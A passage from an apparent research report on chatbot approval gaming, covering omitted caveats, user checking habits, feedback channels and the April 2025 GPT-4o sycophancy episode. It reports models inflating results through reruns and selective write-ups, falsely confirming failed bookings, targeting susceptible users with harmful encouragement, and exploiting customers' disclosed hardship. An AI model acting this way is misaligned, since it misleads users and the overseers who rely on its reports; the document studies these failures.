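Newer models make fewer of the mistakes that these studies used, but they also do longer and more technical work, which takes more expertise to check. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave leading models its own tasks and graded the results against the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the first round, the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

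OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other language models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The result would look clear and rather interesting, and only a reader who knew how such experiments work and looked up the limit would have reason to doubt it.

GPT-6 Astra apparently misunderstood its own results, and nothing in the account suggests that it misreported them deliberately. Readers may well prefer an interesting finding to an admission that the experiment went wrong, so approval could in theory encourage this kind of mistake. The study wasn't designed to test that.

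A second round in November covered six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard, including the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark results. Staff graded the work by hand. Hong and colleagues report that in the first round, the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that needed judgement. These too are shortcomings in the quality of the work, and neither round shows that training on approval produced them. Both rounds do show that specialists who examine the work can find it inadequate even when the model leads on standard tests.

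Epoch's study of AI research, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), provides better evidence of gaming. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with a recent method, invented by people, that neither model had seen. Sol achieved at most 15% of that method's improvement once they allowed for its slower training, and Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

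Both models, when they stopped making progress, repeated almost identical training runs, whose scores varied by chance, and so reported better results than their methods deserved. Suppose a worthless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will then score, on average, about 1.5 points above the method's true average. That score is a real result, and a reader can't discount it without knowing about the other nine runs.

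Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing and for some of the measurements. Both write-ups described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work they had drawn on. The write-ups misled by what they left out, though Owen and Bye note that they weren't directly untrue.

Both models' working notes show that they recognised that repeating the runs would falsely inflate their scores, so they were not simply ignorant of the problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model it was training). Owen and Bye call this likely reward hacking, or scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure is for. They say it could reflect intentional cheating, real confusion or incoherent behaviour.

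It may also be approval gaming, but that is less certain. The reruns raised a numerical score, which isn't the same as a person's approval. The selective write-ups fit better, since they would make the work more impressive to a reader. Epoch's study shows that the models knowingly inflated their results, but it doesn't show why. To show that training on approval caused the selective write-ups, someone would have to vary that training and see whether the write-ups changed, as Wen and colleagues did with their rewards.

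TechRadar's Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If so, misleading reports of this kind should become rarer from these models, though a test for cheating doesn't measure whether people can recognise the cases that remain.

Epoch's researchers found the reruns because they had the models' working notes and checked each result. A specialist with only Sol's write-up would have had little chance of finding them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University met the same difficulty when they assessed 135 research papers written by AI and found integrity defects in 114. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026), the results show the limits of checking only the final manuscript. Most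 people who use a chatbot for analysis see only the final answer, and even an expert can't tell from that what the model left out.

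## Omitted caveats and answers nobody checks

An omission, such as the lease clause missing from the bakery review, can go unnoticed for two separate reasons. The review contains nothing about the clause for the baker to react to, so even a careful reading may not reveal the gap. Also, nobody checks most answers, so even errors that a check would expose can go unnoticed.

### Why a gap is harder to notice than an error

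Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because the reader has to think of the missing point first. A baker who doubts a claim about food-safety rules can look it up, because the claim shows what to look for. The same baker might never think to ask whether the landlord can end the lease early, though they would probably agree that the question is important. An answer with 20 statements gives a reader 20 things to check, but there is no limit to what it might have left out. This is probably why none of Virk and Liu's reviewers named the factors missing from a sales model.

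Consumer psychologists call this *omission neglect*. *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, by Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, reports three experiments on why people's opinions of a product often don't depend on how much they know about it, and why opinions based on little information are too extreme and too confident. They found that people give too much weight to whatever information they have. Someone who reads that a camera has an excellent zoom, and nothing about its battery, should form a moderate opinion but often forms a strong one. This happens particularly when people judge one product by itself, which is how most users read a chatbot's answer.

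Noticing the gap doesn't always help. According to Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney (2026), in *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge*, people who realise that information is missing often fill the gap with an inference, which then feels like knowledge and makes them more confident. A baker who wonders about the lease may assume that the review would have mentioned any problem with it. That's reasonable if a good lawyer wrote the review, but not if it came from a chatbot that tends to leave out bad news.

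Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, found that people who were thinking in concrete terms noticed missing information more and judged more moderately. A baker about to sign a lease may therefore think of questions that didn't come up when the bakery was only an idea. But these experiments concern consumer products, and most shoppers know roughly which features to ask about. Few people know what to ask about a commercial lease, so omissions from a chatbot's advice may be even harder to notice.

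### Readers who already knew what was missing

Someone who knows the full answer can see an omission much more easily. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) studied scientists reading a model's answers to questions about the scientists' own papers. The team first sorted the faults in 68 answers into 20 patterns in seven categories, one of which is incomplete answers. Ten other scientists then each chose three papers they had written and asked 12 questions about them. They criticised the answers first without a checklist, then with one drawn from the schema. The table shows how many scientists pointed out each of several faults at each stage.

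| Fault in the answer | Without the checklist | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Lacked details | 8 | 1 |
| Gave an incomplete definition | 6 | 1 |
| Ignored a whole section | 4 | 1 |
| Ignored a whole paper | 1 | 2 |
| Made up citation details | 1 | 8 |

All ten scientists noticed some kind of incomplete answer without the checklist. They had written both the papers and the questions, so they knew what a full answer should contain. Yet most overlooked made-up citation details, which were visible on the page, until they used the checklist. The paper's table puts that number at eight, but its text lists only five. Authors remember the main point of their paper better than its page numbers. Whether readers recognise an omission therefore depends mainly on whether they already know what is missing.

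Most people who ask a chatbot about a document do so because they haven't read it. The scientists worried that such readers would not know that an answer had ignored an important section or a whole paper. One question asked how a team had characterised its microphones before deploying them. The answer correctly listed four types of measurement but left out the calibration settings and test conditions, and the experts thought it would mislead readers without them. To an outsider, the answer would look complete and rather technical. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested Mixtral 8x7B, a small and now old model, so the frequency of these faults is weak evidence about current chatbots. Their finding about which readers notice which faults should hold up better, because it depends more on the reader than on the model.

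Like the scientists, doctors who review AI summaries can check them against the original material, in this case the patient's record. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on summaries of patients' charts. When they found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information. But we can't tell from their comments how many omissions they missed. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-written clinical notes, warns that omissions may be especially hard to identify because the reviewer has to notice what is absent.

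Omissions also seem to be more common than hallucinations in such notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues, who had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences and found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%.

Not every omission is a fault, though. According to *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions and one invention. Six physicians who wrote notes on the same cases by hand left out the same items in 21 of 36 notes, so the items may not have mattered much. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, the AI's summaries scored higher than the clinicians' in 25 of 70 cases, partly because they left out less. A complaint about an omission is harder to settle than one about a false statement,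 because someone has to decide what the answer should have included, and competent people may disagree.

### Caveats that models have dropped

None of these clinical studies shows that approval caused the omissions. An omitted caveat is approval gaming only if approval rewards leaving it out, and the best evidence for such a reward is about hedges, such as "I'm not certain".

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared answers that human raters chose with answers they rejected. The raters were biased against hedges but did not favour emphatic wording. A reward model also scored plain statements higher than emphatic ones, with averages of 4.03 and 0.82. Models trained with RLHF used more emphatic expressions than hedges, while versions without that training used more hedges. These results are direct evidence that dropping a qualification earns approval.

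The bias persists in newer reward models. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), every reward model tested preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to a wrong answer that expressed uncertainty. When the correct answer expressed uncertainty, the models' accuracy in choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%. The researchers greatly reduced the bias by adjusting the rewards, so a developer who knows about it can reduce it.

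A missing hedge matters because people act on hedges. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to exactly the turns in which the AI was wrong. People then accepted 34% of the wrong turns instead of 59%, and their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. In another version, the AI hedged based on an imperfect estimate of its own uncertainty. People accepted 62% of the errors it failed to flag, compared with 56% without any hedging. That difference may be due to chance, but it would make sense if people took the absence of a warning as reassurance.

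The evidence about approval is weaker for medical disclaimers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions, checking whether answers explicitly said that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models.

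The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and rates differed widely between developers. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash still included disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers in 2024. Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall for medical images, to 1.05% in 2025, but that figure doesn't match their rates for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers for 26–69% of images, depending on the type, and a simple average over the four 2025 models is about 10%.

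Sharma and colleagues could not determine the cause, because developers don't publish how they design these safety features. Approval may have contributed. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), a US survey, found that people disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes but welcomed advice to check results. Developers may also have removed the disclaimers deliberately, perhaps because the models had improved. Among models that interpreted images, the more accurate ones tended to include fewer disclaimers. The loss may also matter less than it seems, because Sharma's study did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. A specific warning about a drug interaction is also more useful than a general statement that the chatbot isn't a doctor.

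Summaries of research can omit specific caveats. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. One trial had found that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the dose and the length of the trial, and a reader would need the original to notice the omission.

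Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 stated a broad conclusion of this kind, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, 89 of LLaMA 3.3's and 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, so a user who asked for accuracy could end up with fewer caveats. Some of these changes may be harmless, because the count includes findings changed from the past tense to the present.

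Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that human raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers, but they did not test this. Other causes clearly contribute. At the least random setting, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at a more typical one. A caveat can also be lost before the model writes anything. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that in some fields, a language model rated a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion. The study covered only one model and one publisher, but it suggests that a chatbot that can open only the abstract may overstate the result even if it was never trained to win approval.

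Approval is therefore known to affect hedges, and it plausibly affects disclaimers and summaries. These studies don't measure its effect on omissions like the lease clause.

### What prompts people to check

Kelley and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in May 2025 and found that 70% believed generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. They also asked an open question about whether people checked its results, and if so why and how. Of the 890 people who gave valid answers, 75% indicated that they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% indicated that they rarely or never checked. Those who didn't check mostly said that the task was unimportant, that they trusted the AI or that checking would defeat the purpose of using it.

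In 11% of the answers, people said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they know. The real share may be higher, since this counts only people who thought to mention it. Checking on suspicion saves a lot of time and works well for obvious mistakes. But Kelley and colleagues warn that it may lead users to skip checking when the output's only errors are hard to detect.

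The formula for reports, R = N × c × r × s, shows how much this matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, users routinely check 5% of answers and also check any that look suspicious. Clumsy errors look suspicious half the time and polished errors 2% of the time. When users check an answer, they recognise 80% of clumsy errors and 20% of polished ones.

| Kind of error | Found by routine checks alone | Found by routine and suspicion |
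|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 4% | 42% |
| Polished | 1% | 1.4% |

When users make only routine checks, they find a clumsy error four times as often as a polished one. When they also check answers that look suspicious, they find the clumsy error 30 times as often. The gap widens because polish now also makes people less likely to check the answer, in addition to making them less likely to recognise the fault if they do. An omitted caveat is an extreme case, since a missing sentence can't look suspicious.

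People who check everything avoid this problem, because they check polished answers as often as clumsy ones, but they can still miss omissions. A quarter of respondents' answers mentioned comparing results with other sources, such as search engines and websites. If the baker looked up every claim in the review, they would all turn out to be true, and the baker would trust the review more. Asking a second adviser the original question would work better, because the second answer might mention the lease. A few of Kelley and colleagues' respondents compare several AI tools, though tools with similar training may leave out the same things.

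### What people do when they have the chance to check

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, people clicked on a link in the summary in 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits and were less likely to end their browsing session.

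People may be answering surveys truthfully, since someone who checks one answer in a hundred can honestly claim to check "sometimes". c is a share of answers, so it could be very low even if 75% of people check sometimes. Clicks are an imperfect measure of checking too. Many searches aren't worth checking, people can check by running another search, and some who open a source just want to read more.

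People rarely open sources even when their task is to judge an answer. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to use nine chatbots and evaluate the accuracy of the answers. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even for chatbots whose references were less accurate. The study is small, but asking the students to evaluate accuracy should have made them check sources more often than people do in ordinary use.

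Links that nobody opens can still make an answer look reliable. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), researchers told six models to cite their sources, and the models did so in 85–98% of responses. A model's citation rate did not predict its accuracy.

A more controlled study, *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), recorded the pages 199 people visited while they answered six factual questions. Participants saw a chatbot's answer to each question and could search the web or use other AI tools. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Some participants always checked and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as their trust in chatbots, and less on the answer itself.

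If that holds in ordinary use, suspicion matters less than in the example above, and people are more likely to check polished errors. Yazan and colleagues report that people who consulted other AI sources were more accurate overall, but when the chatbot was wrong, neither AI sources nor ordinary websites made a significant difference to accuracy. These were short factual questions with one right answer, which should be much easier to check than a business plan.

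How an answer looks may still affect whether people question it. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. When Claude produced a document, program or other finished product, users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. Anthropic suggests that users may see no need to question work that looks finished. But people may also use such products for tasks where facts matter less, or test them outside the chat, where their checks couldn't be included in the analysis.

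### Checking as trust grows

Users have less reason to check a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they had checked results at first but stopped as they came to trust the AI. Stopping is sensible if the AI is as reliable as they think. But users judge a chatbot's reliability by the mistakes they notice. If the landlord never uses the clause, the baker will remember the review as good advice and may check the next one less carefully.

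When users check less, the developer also gets a distorted view of the error rate. Suppose that errors fall from 10% of answers to 2%, and that users reduce their checking in proportion, from 30% of answers to 6%. Assume that every check of a wrong answer finds the error. Users would then find 0.12 errors per 100 answers instead of 3, a 25-fold fall, although the error rate fell only fivefold. They would still be better off, since the errors they miss would fall from 7 per 100 answers to about 1.9. But the developer would hear about 6% of the errors instead of 30%, and might think the model had improved far more than it had.

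Experience with chatbots could make people easier or harder to mislead. In Yazan and colleagues' study, frequent users trusted chatbots more, and an increase in trust of one standard deviation roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. A warm tone had an effect of about the same size. But frequent users also knew more about chatbots, and people who knew more were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. The study didn't follow people over time, so it can't show which effect is stronger as they gain experience.

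Checking seems most likely to last when it doesn't depend on trust. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents check because their employer requires it or the result will go to a client. They have reason to continue even if they haven't found a mistake in months. The baker has no such rule, and neither do most people who ask a chatbot about their own affairs.

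## How user reactions reach the developer, and what is lost

Users who notice a fault rarely write to the developer about it. Developers learn from users mostly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, votes between two answers, and whether people come back. Far fewer people write messages or public posts, though these can explain what was wrong.

Users' ratings are a poor way to find approval gaming because they measure the approval being gamed. An answer that successfully games approval pleases the user and raises the ratings, so a developer who judges by ratings will count it as an improvement.

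### Thumbs and hearts

Meta has tested training a chatbot on the hearts that users can add to replies from Meta AI (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested each resulting chatbot on at least a million prompts from real users.

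Hearts rose by 9.7% when the new reward had a small weight and by 28% with a larger one. If 10 replies in 10,000 got a heart before, a 28% increase adds about three more. When the researchers read the replies, the most visible change was a more "positive and bubbly" tone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell somewhat. When hearts had too much weight, the model began ending messages with "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often leave a heart as they close a conversation.

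The reward model trained on hearts also sometimes scored correct refusals too low, because users rarely react warmly to a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped. An unwelcome caveat could easily lower an answer's score for the same reason.

Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score closely tracked the change in hearts from real users (a correlation of 0.95). Han and colleagues therefore suggest using the score to block releases that users would like less. They add that it should be used with other checks, because on its own it would give too much weight to a positive tone. A version that flattered less might well fail such a test.

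A thumbs-down registers dissatisfaction, including with flattery, but usually not the reason for it. According to Anthropic, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on Claude.ai also sends the company the full text of the conversation. Staff could find a fault in a conversation that the user liked, but a thumbs-up gives them no reason to look for one.

### Votes between answers, and return visits

When users vote between two answers, they can compare them, whereas they normally see only one. A baker who sees one review that praises the plan and another that questions the renewal rate can at least tell that the reviews differ, but the vote records only which one the baker preferred.

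People may want agreement most when the question matters to them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, the margin in favour of more agreeable answers rose from 7.8 percentage points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. Among crowdworkers who only imagined having written the prompts, the margin fell from 12.5 points to 2.9. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so personal involvement may not explain the contrast. If it does, ratings from real users are least reliable on the questions where bad advice does the most harm.

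One remedy is to record why people prefer an answer. On OpenAI's alignment blog, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) describe a dataset that pairs contested prompts with explicit criteria, so that a developer can see which values influenced a crowd's choice. This could reveal that people chose an answer for its warmth, but not that the answer omitted something none of them noticed.

Return visits can reflect whether an answer worked, because users have had some time to find out. Someone whose code crashed, for example, may not come back. But pleasing answers also bring people back, so return visits repeat some of the information already in the ratings. At Meta, new users who gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of their first day's replies had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week. The same increase in thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds.

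Heavy use can be a bad sign. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Heavy use may have caused these outcomes, or unhappy people may use chatbots more. Either way, a developer that measures success by daily users would count these people as successes.

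A fix that makes a model less validating can look like a failure by the same count. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

OpenAI acknowledged part of the problem in August 2025, shortly before the release of GPT-5, when it wrote that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". Measuring usefulness later should help with faults that users eventually notice and attribute to the chatbot, but it won't help with advice whose quality they can never judge.

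### Messages and public posts

A developer can learn things from a written message that its sender doesn't know. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. These users were delighted, and a thumbs-up from each of them would have looked like success. Altman forwarded the emails to colleagues and asked them to investigate, and Jason Kwon, the company's strategy chief, told the Times that this alerted OpenAI to the new behaviour.

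OpenAI learned about such conversations from the emails of a few enthusiasts, which could not show how common the conversations were. The company already had the conversations, but its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and did not yet look for signs of psychological distress.

Public posts reach other users as well as the developer, so one person's discovery can prompt thousands to check for the same fault. Users tend to post faults that are funny, extreme and easy to show in one screenshot, such as a chatbot's praise for a joke business. Few want to publish its advice about their marriage, and a wrong profit forecast makes a dull screenshot even if someone notices the error.

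The volume of posts does not show how many users share a view, or whether the view is a complaint about gaming. The users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o in early 2026 were defending an agreeable model. Fortune (2026) put that model's remaining daily users at 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, or perhaps 100,000 people.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Nearly all of these channels played a part in OpenAI's April update, the best-documented case of a company withdrawing a sycophantic model. OpenAI tests many small changes to a model's training separately and then combines the promising ones. Here, these included the new reward based on thumbs ratings, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

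OpenAI then ran several checks on the combined model. Offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Those users seemed to like it. Four employees told the Times that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

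Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The Times gives a less favourable account, in which three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts may describe different groups or stages of testing, but in both, people noticed something before launch that did not show up in the numbers.

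OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its launch process, so the testers had only an impression to weigh against several good scores. OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called the release the wrong decision. The programmer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the people who had tried the model.

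The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints started at once. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes another exchange, which involved a choice between a favourite kitchen appliance and the safety of five animals. VentureBeat (2025) also reported more serious examples, in which the model supported delusions and destructive ideas.

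On Sunday 27 April, after what The Decoder (2025) called a wave of complaints on social media, Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night, to reduce the damage, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, the instructions it receives before every conversation. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

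The timing suggests that public posts mattered a good deal, though they were not OpenAI's only evidence. The company says it spent the two days after the release monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, but does not say which of these led it to act. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up.

Users liked the update in the A/B test and attacked it a few days later. Both can happen because the test averages everyone's ratings, while users who dislike an update are more likely to post about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users gave the old version a thumbs-up in 80% of their ratings. With the new version, 95% of users are slightly happier and give a thumbs-up 83% of the time, while the other 5% hate the flattery and do so 40% of the time. If everyone rates equally often, the average is about 81%, and the new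 version wins the test. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so 5% would be 25 million people. If one in 10,000 of them posted about it, there would be 2,500 critical posts.

Users may also have liked the praise at first but found it irritating after a few days. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

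### An early catch or an extreme case

The episode is encouraging for anyone who favours learning from release. The public exposed a serious fault within about two days, after both the offline evaluations and the A/B test had missed it. The posts revealed more than plain flattery, because users like the inventor of the cereal cafe deliberately proposed ideas they knew were bad. They could therefore recognise agreement that a sincere user might have taken for advice. OpenAI later added sycophancy evaluations and committed to blocking a launch based on testers' negative impressions, even when A/B tests look good.

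The less encouraging reading is that the version OpenAI restored may still have been sycophantic. According to the Times, it was an update from late March, and Altman's remark about "the last couple of" updates covered it too. OpenAI chose it to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company described it as more balanced, which doesn't rule out sycophancy. GPT-4o remained the default until August.

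The Times reports that during that spring and summer, ChatGPT acted as an echo chamber for some people who talked to it for many hours a day. Its reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalised and three died. These cases can't show how much the milder sycophancy contributed. Some may have begun under other versions, and with hundreds of millions of users, some people will have a crisis while using ChatGPT whatever it says. But the cases do show that the remaining behaviour couldn't be assumed safe just because the public outcry had ended.

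Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) cites a broader criticism from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who saw the update as a symptom of OpenAI optimising for engagement.

Both readings are partly right. Users quickly caught a sudden increase in sycophancy, but they did not get the earlier level corrected, as we would expect if users respond to change. OpenAI wrote that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but it had no measurement of sycophancy and had been relying on users' approval instead.

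The episode is also weaker evidence that mass use exposes approval gaming than the dates suggest, because the company's own testers noticed the problem first. The public added pressure that OpenAI could not override with favorable A/B test results.

### How users rated conversations that put them at risk

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at ratings in everyday use, rather than the response to a single, conspicuous change like the April update. The study used Claude to classify more than 500,000 rated Claude.ai conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The classification covered whether the chatbot might be distorting the user's beliefs (such as by confirming that they are the target of a conspiracy), taking over their value judgments (such as by declaring a partner "toxic") or taking over their actions (such as by writing every message in a courtship).

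The researchers call this disempowerment potential, because a transcript usually can't show whether harm followed. Some conversations did contain signs of harm, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. The table compares the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for all rated conversations.

| What the chatbot may have distorted | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
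|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

Users rated the risky conversations favourably in all three categories. The bottom two rows suggest that people rate a conversation lower once they regret it, but this is partly due to how the researchers identified those cases. They often relied on users' own words of regret, so the group consists largely of people who had recognised the problem and returned to say so. It excludes people who regretted a message but never reopened the conversation.

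The top row is more troubling for deployment-based detection. People who had adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, still gave more thumbs-up than average. Users who believe what the chatbot has confirmed see no reason to complain.

These ratings don't prove that users prefer being misled. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. People who click the thumbs buttons may also differ from those who don't. And not every case is approval gaming, since some users asked for a script and got it. However, sycophantic validation was the most common way the chatbot risked distorting beliefs.

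In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300, had severe potential to distort beliefs. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. If users rate them like the conversations in the table, these cases raise the product's average rating.

A developer doesn't have to train on raw user ratings. The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, drew up to 32 answers to each and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers did not change the rate of disempowering ones much. So this reward model did not favour the disempowering answers that users apparently liked, but it did not select against them either.

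The feedback pool also changes as models improve. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose during the year. One possible reason is that users had fewer basic failures to complain about, so personal conversations made up more of the sample. A developer who sees a category of feedback grow can't tell from that alone whether the behaviour has become more common.

### Gaming aimed at some users and not others

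The April update flattered nearly everyone, which is why so many people could notice it. A model could also learn to please each kind of user differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by a language model.

In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist to simulated users who were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. Some users rewarded encouragement and the rest rewarded sound advice. When only 2% rewarded encouragement, the trained model learned to recognise them from their character descriptions. It encouraged them in the harmful behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions included hints that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result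 held in a further test without those hints.

The idealised formula for RLHF helps to explain why 2% is enough. It reweights the possible answers to each prompt separately, so when a prompt reveals a susceptible user, the other 98% of users don't affect the probabilities of the answers. In practice, what a model learns from one group also affects how it answers others. This could protect a small group, but it didn't in these experiments.

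Average ratings would hide such a change. If the 2% went from approving half of their answers to 90%, overall approval would rise by 0.8 points, which would look to the developer like a small success. Standard sycophancy tests did not show the change either, as the trained model scored no differently from the original when 2% of users were susceptible.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking system failed without the user seeing it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, which earned a thumbs-up. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. Users would eventually discover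 that they had no ticket after a false confirmation, but they might never suspect that the chatbot had steered them away from booking.

These results come from simulated users whom the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour. They show that a model can learn through training to identify such users if they exist and reveal themselves, but not how many there are. Williams and colleagues argue that real users are easier to game in this way than paid raters, because a chatbot usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, whereas a user's messages contain many personal clues.

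Later work makes parts of the mechanism more plausible. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the role of a company's assistant with a hidden sales goal. One customer, who said money was extremely tight, asked an airline's assistant whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund every time when it had no sales goal, but with the goal it gave the customer's tight budget as a reason to take the voucher. Twelve of the 15 models used disclosed distress or money trouble in this way, though GPT-6.1-sol almost never followed the goal.

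This was obedience to a business rather than approval gaming, but it shows that models can turn a personal disclosure against the person who made it. Such exploitation is also hard to spot from outside. Detectors the researchers trained for this task identified exploitative replies with 79% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, and general-purpose language models averaged at most 62%. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Sabour and others in which advisers with a hidden objective greatly raised the odds that people would choose the worse option, yet participants still rated those advisers as helpful.

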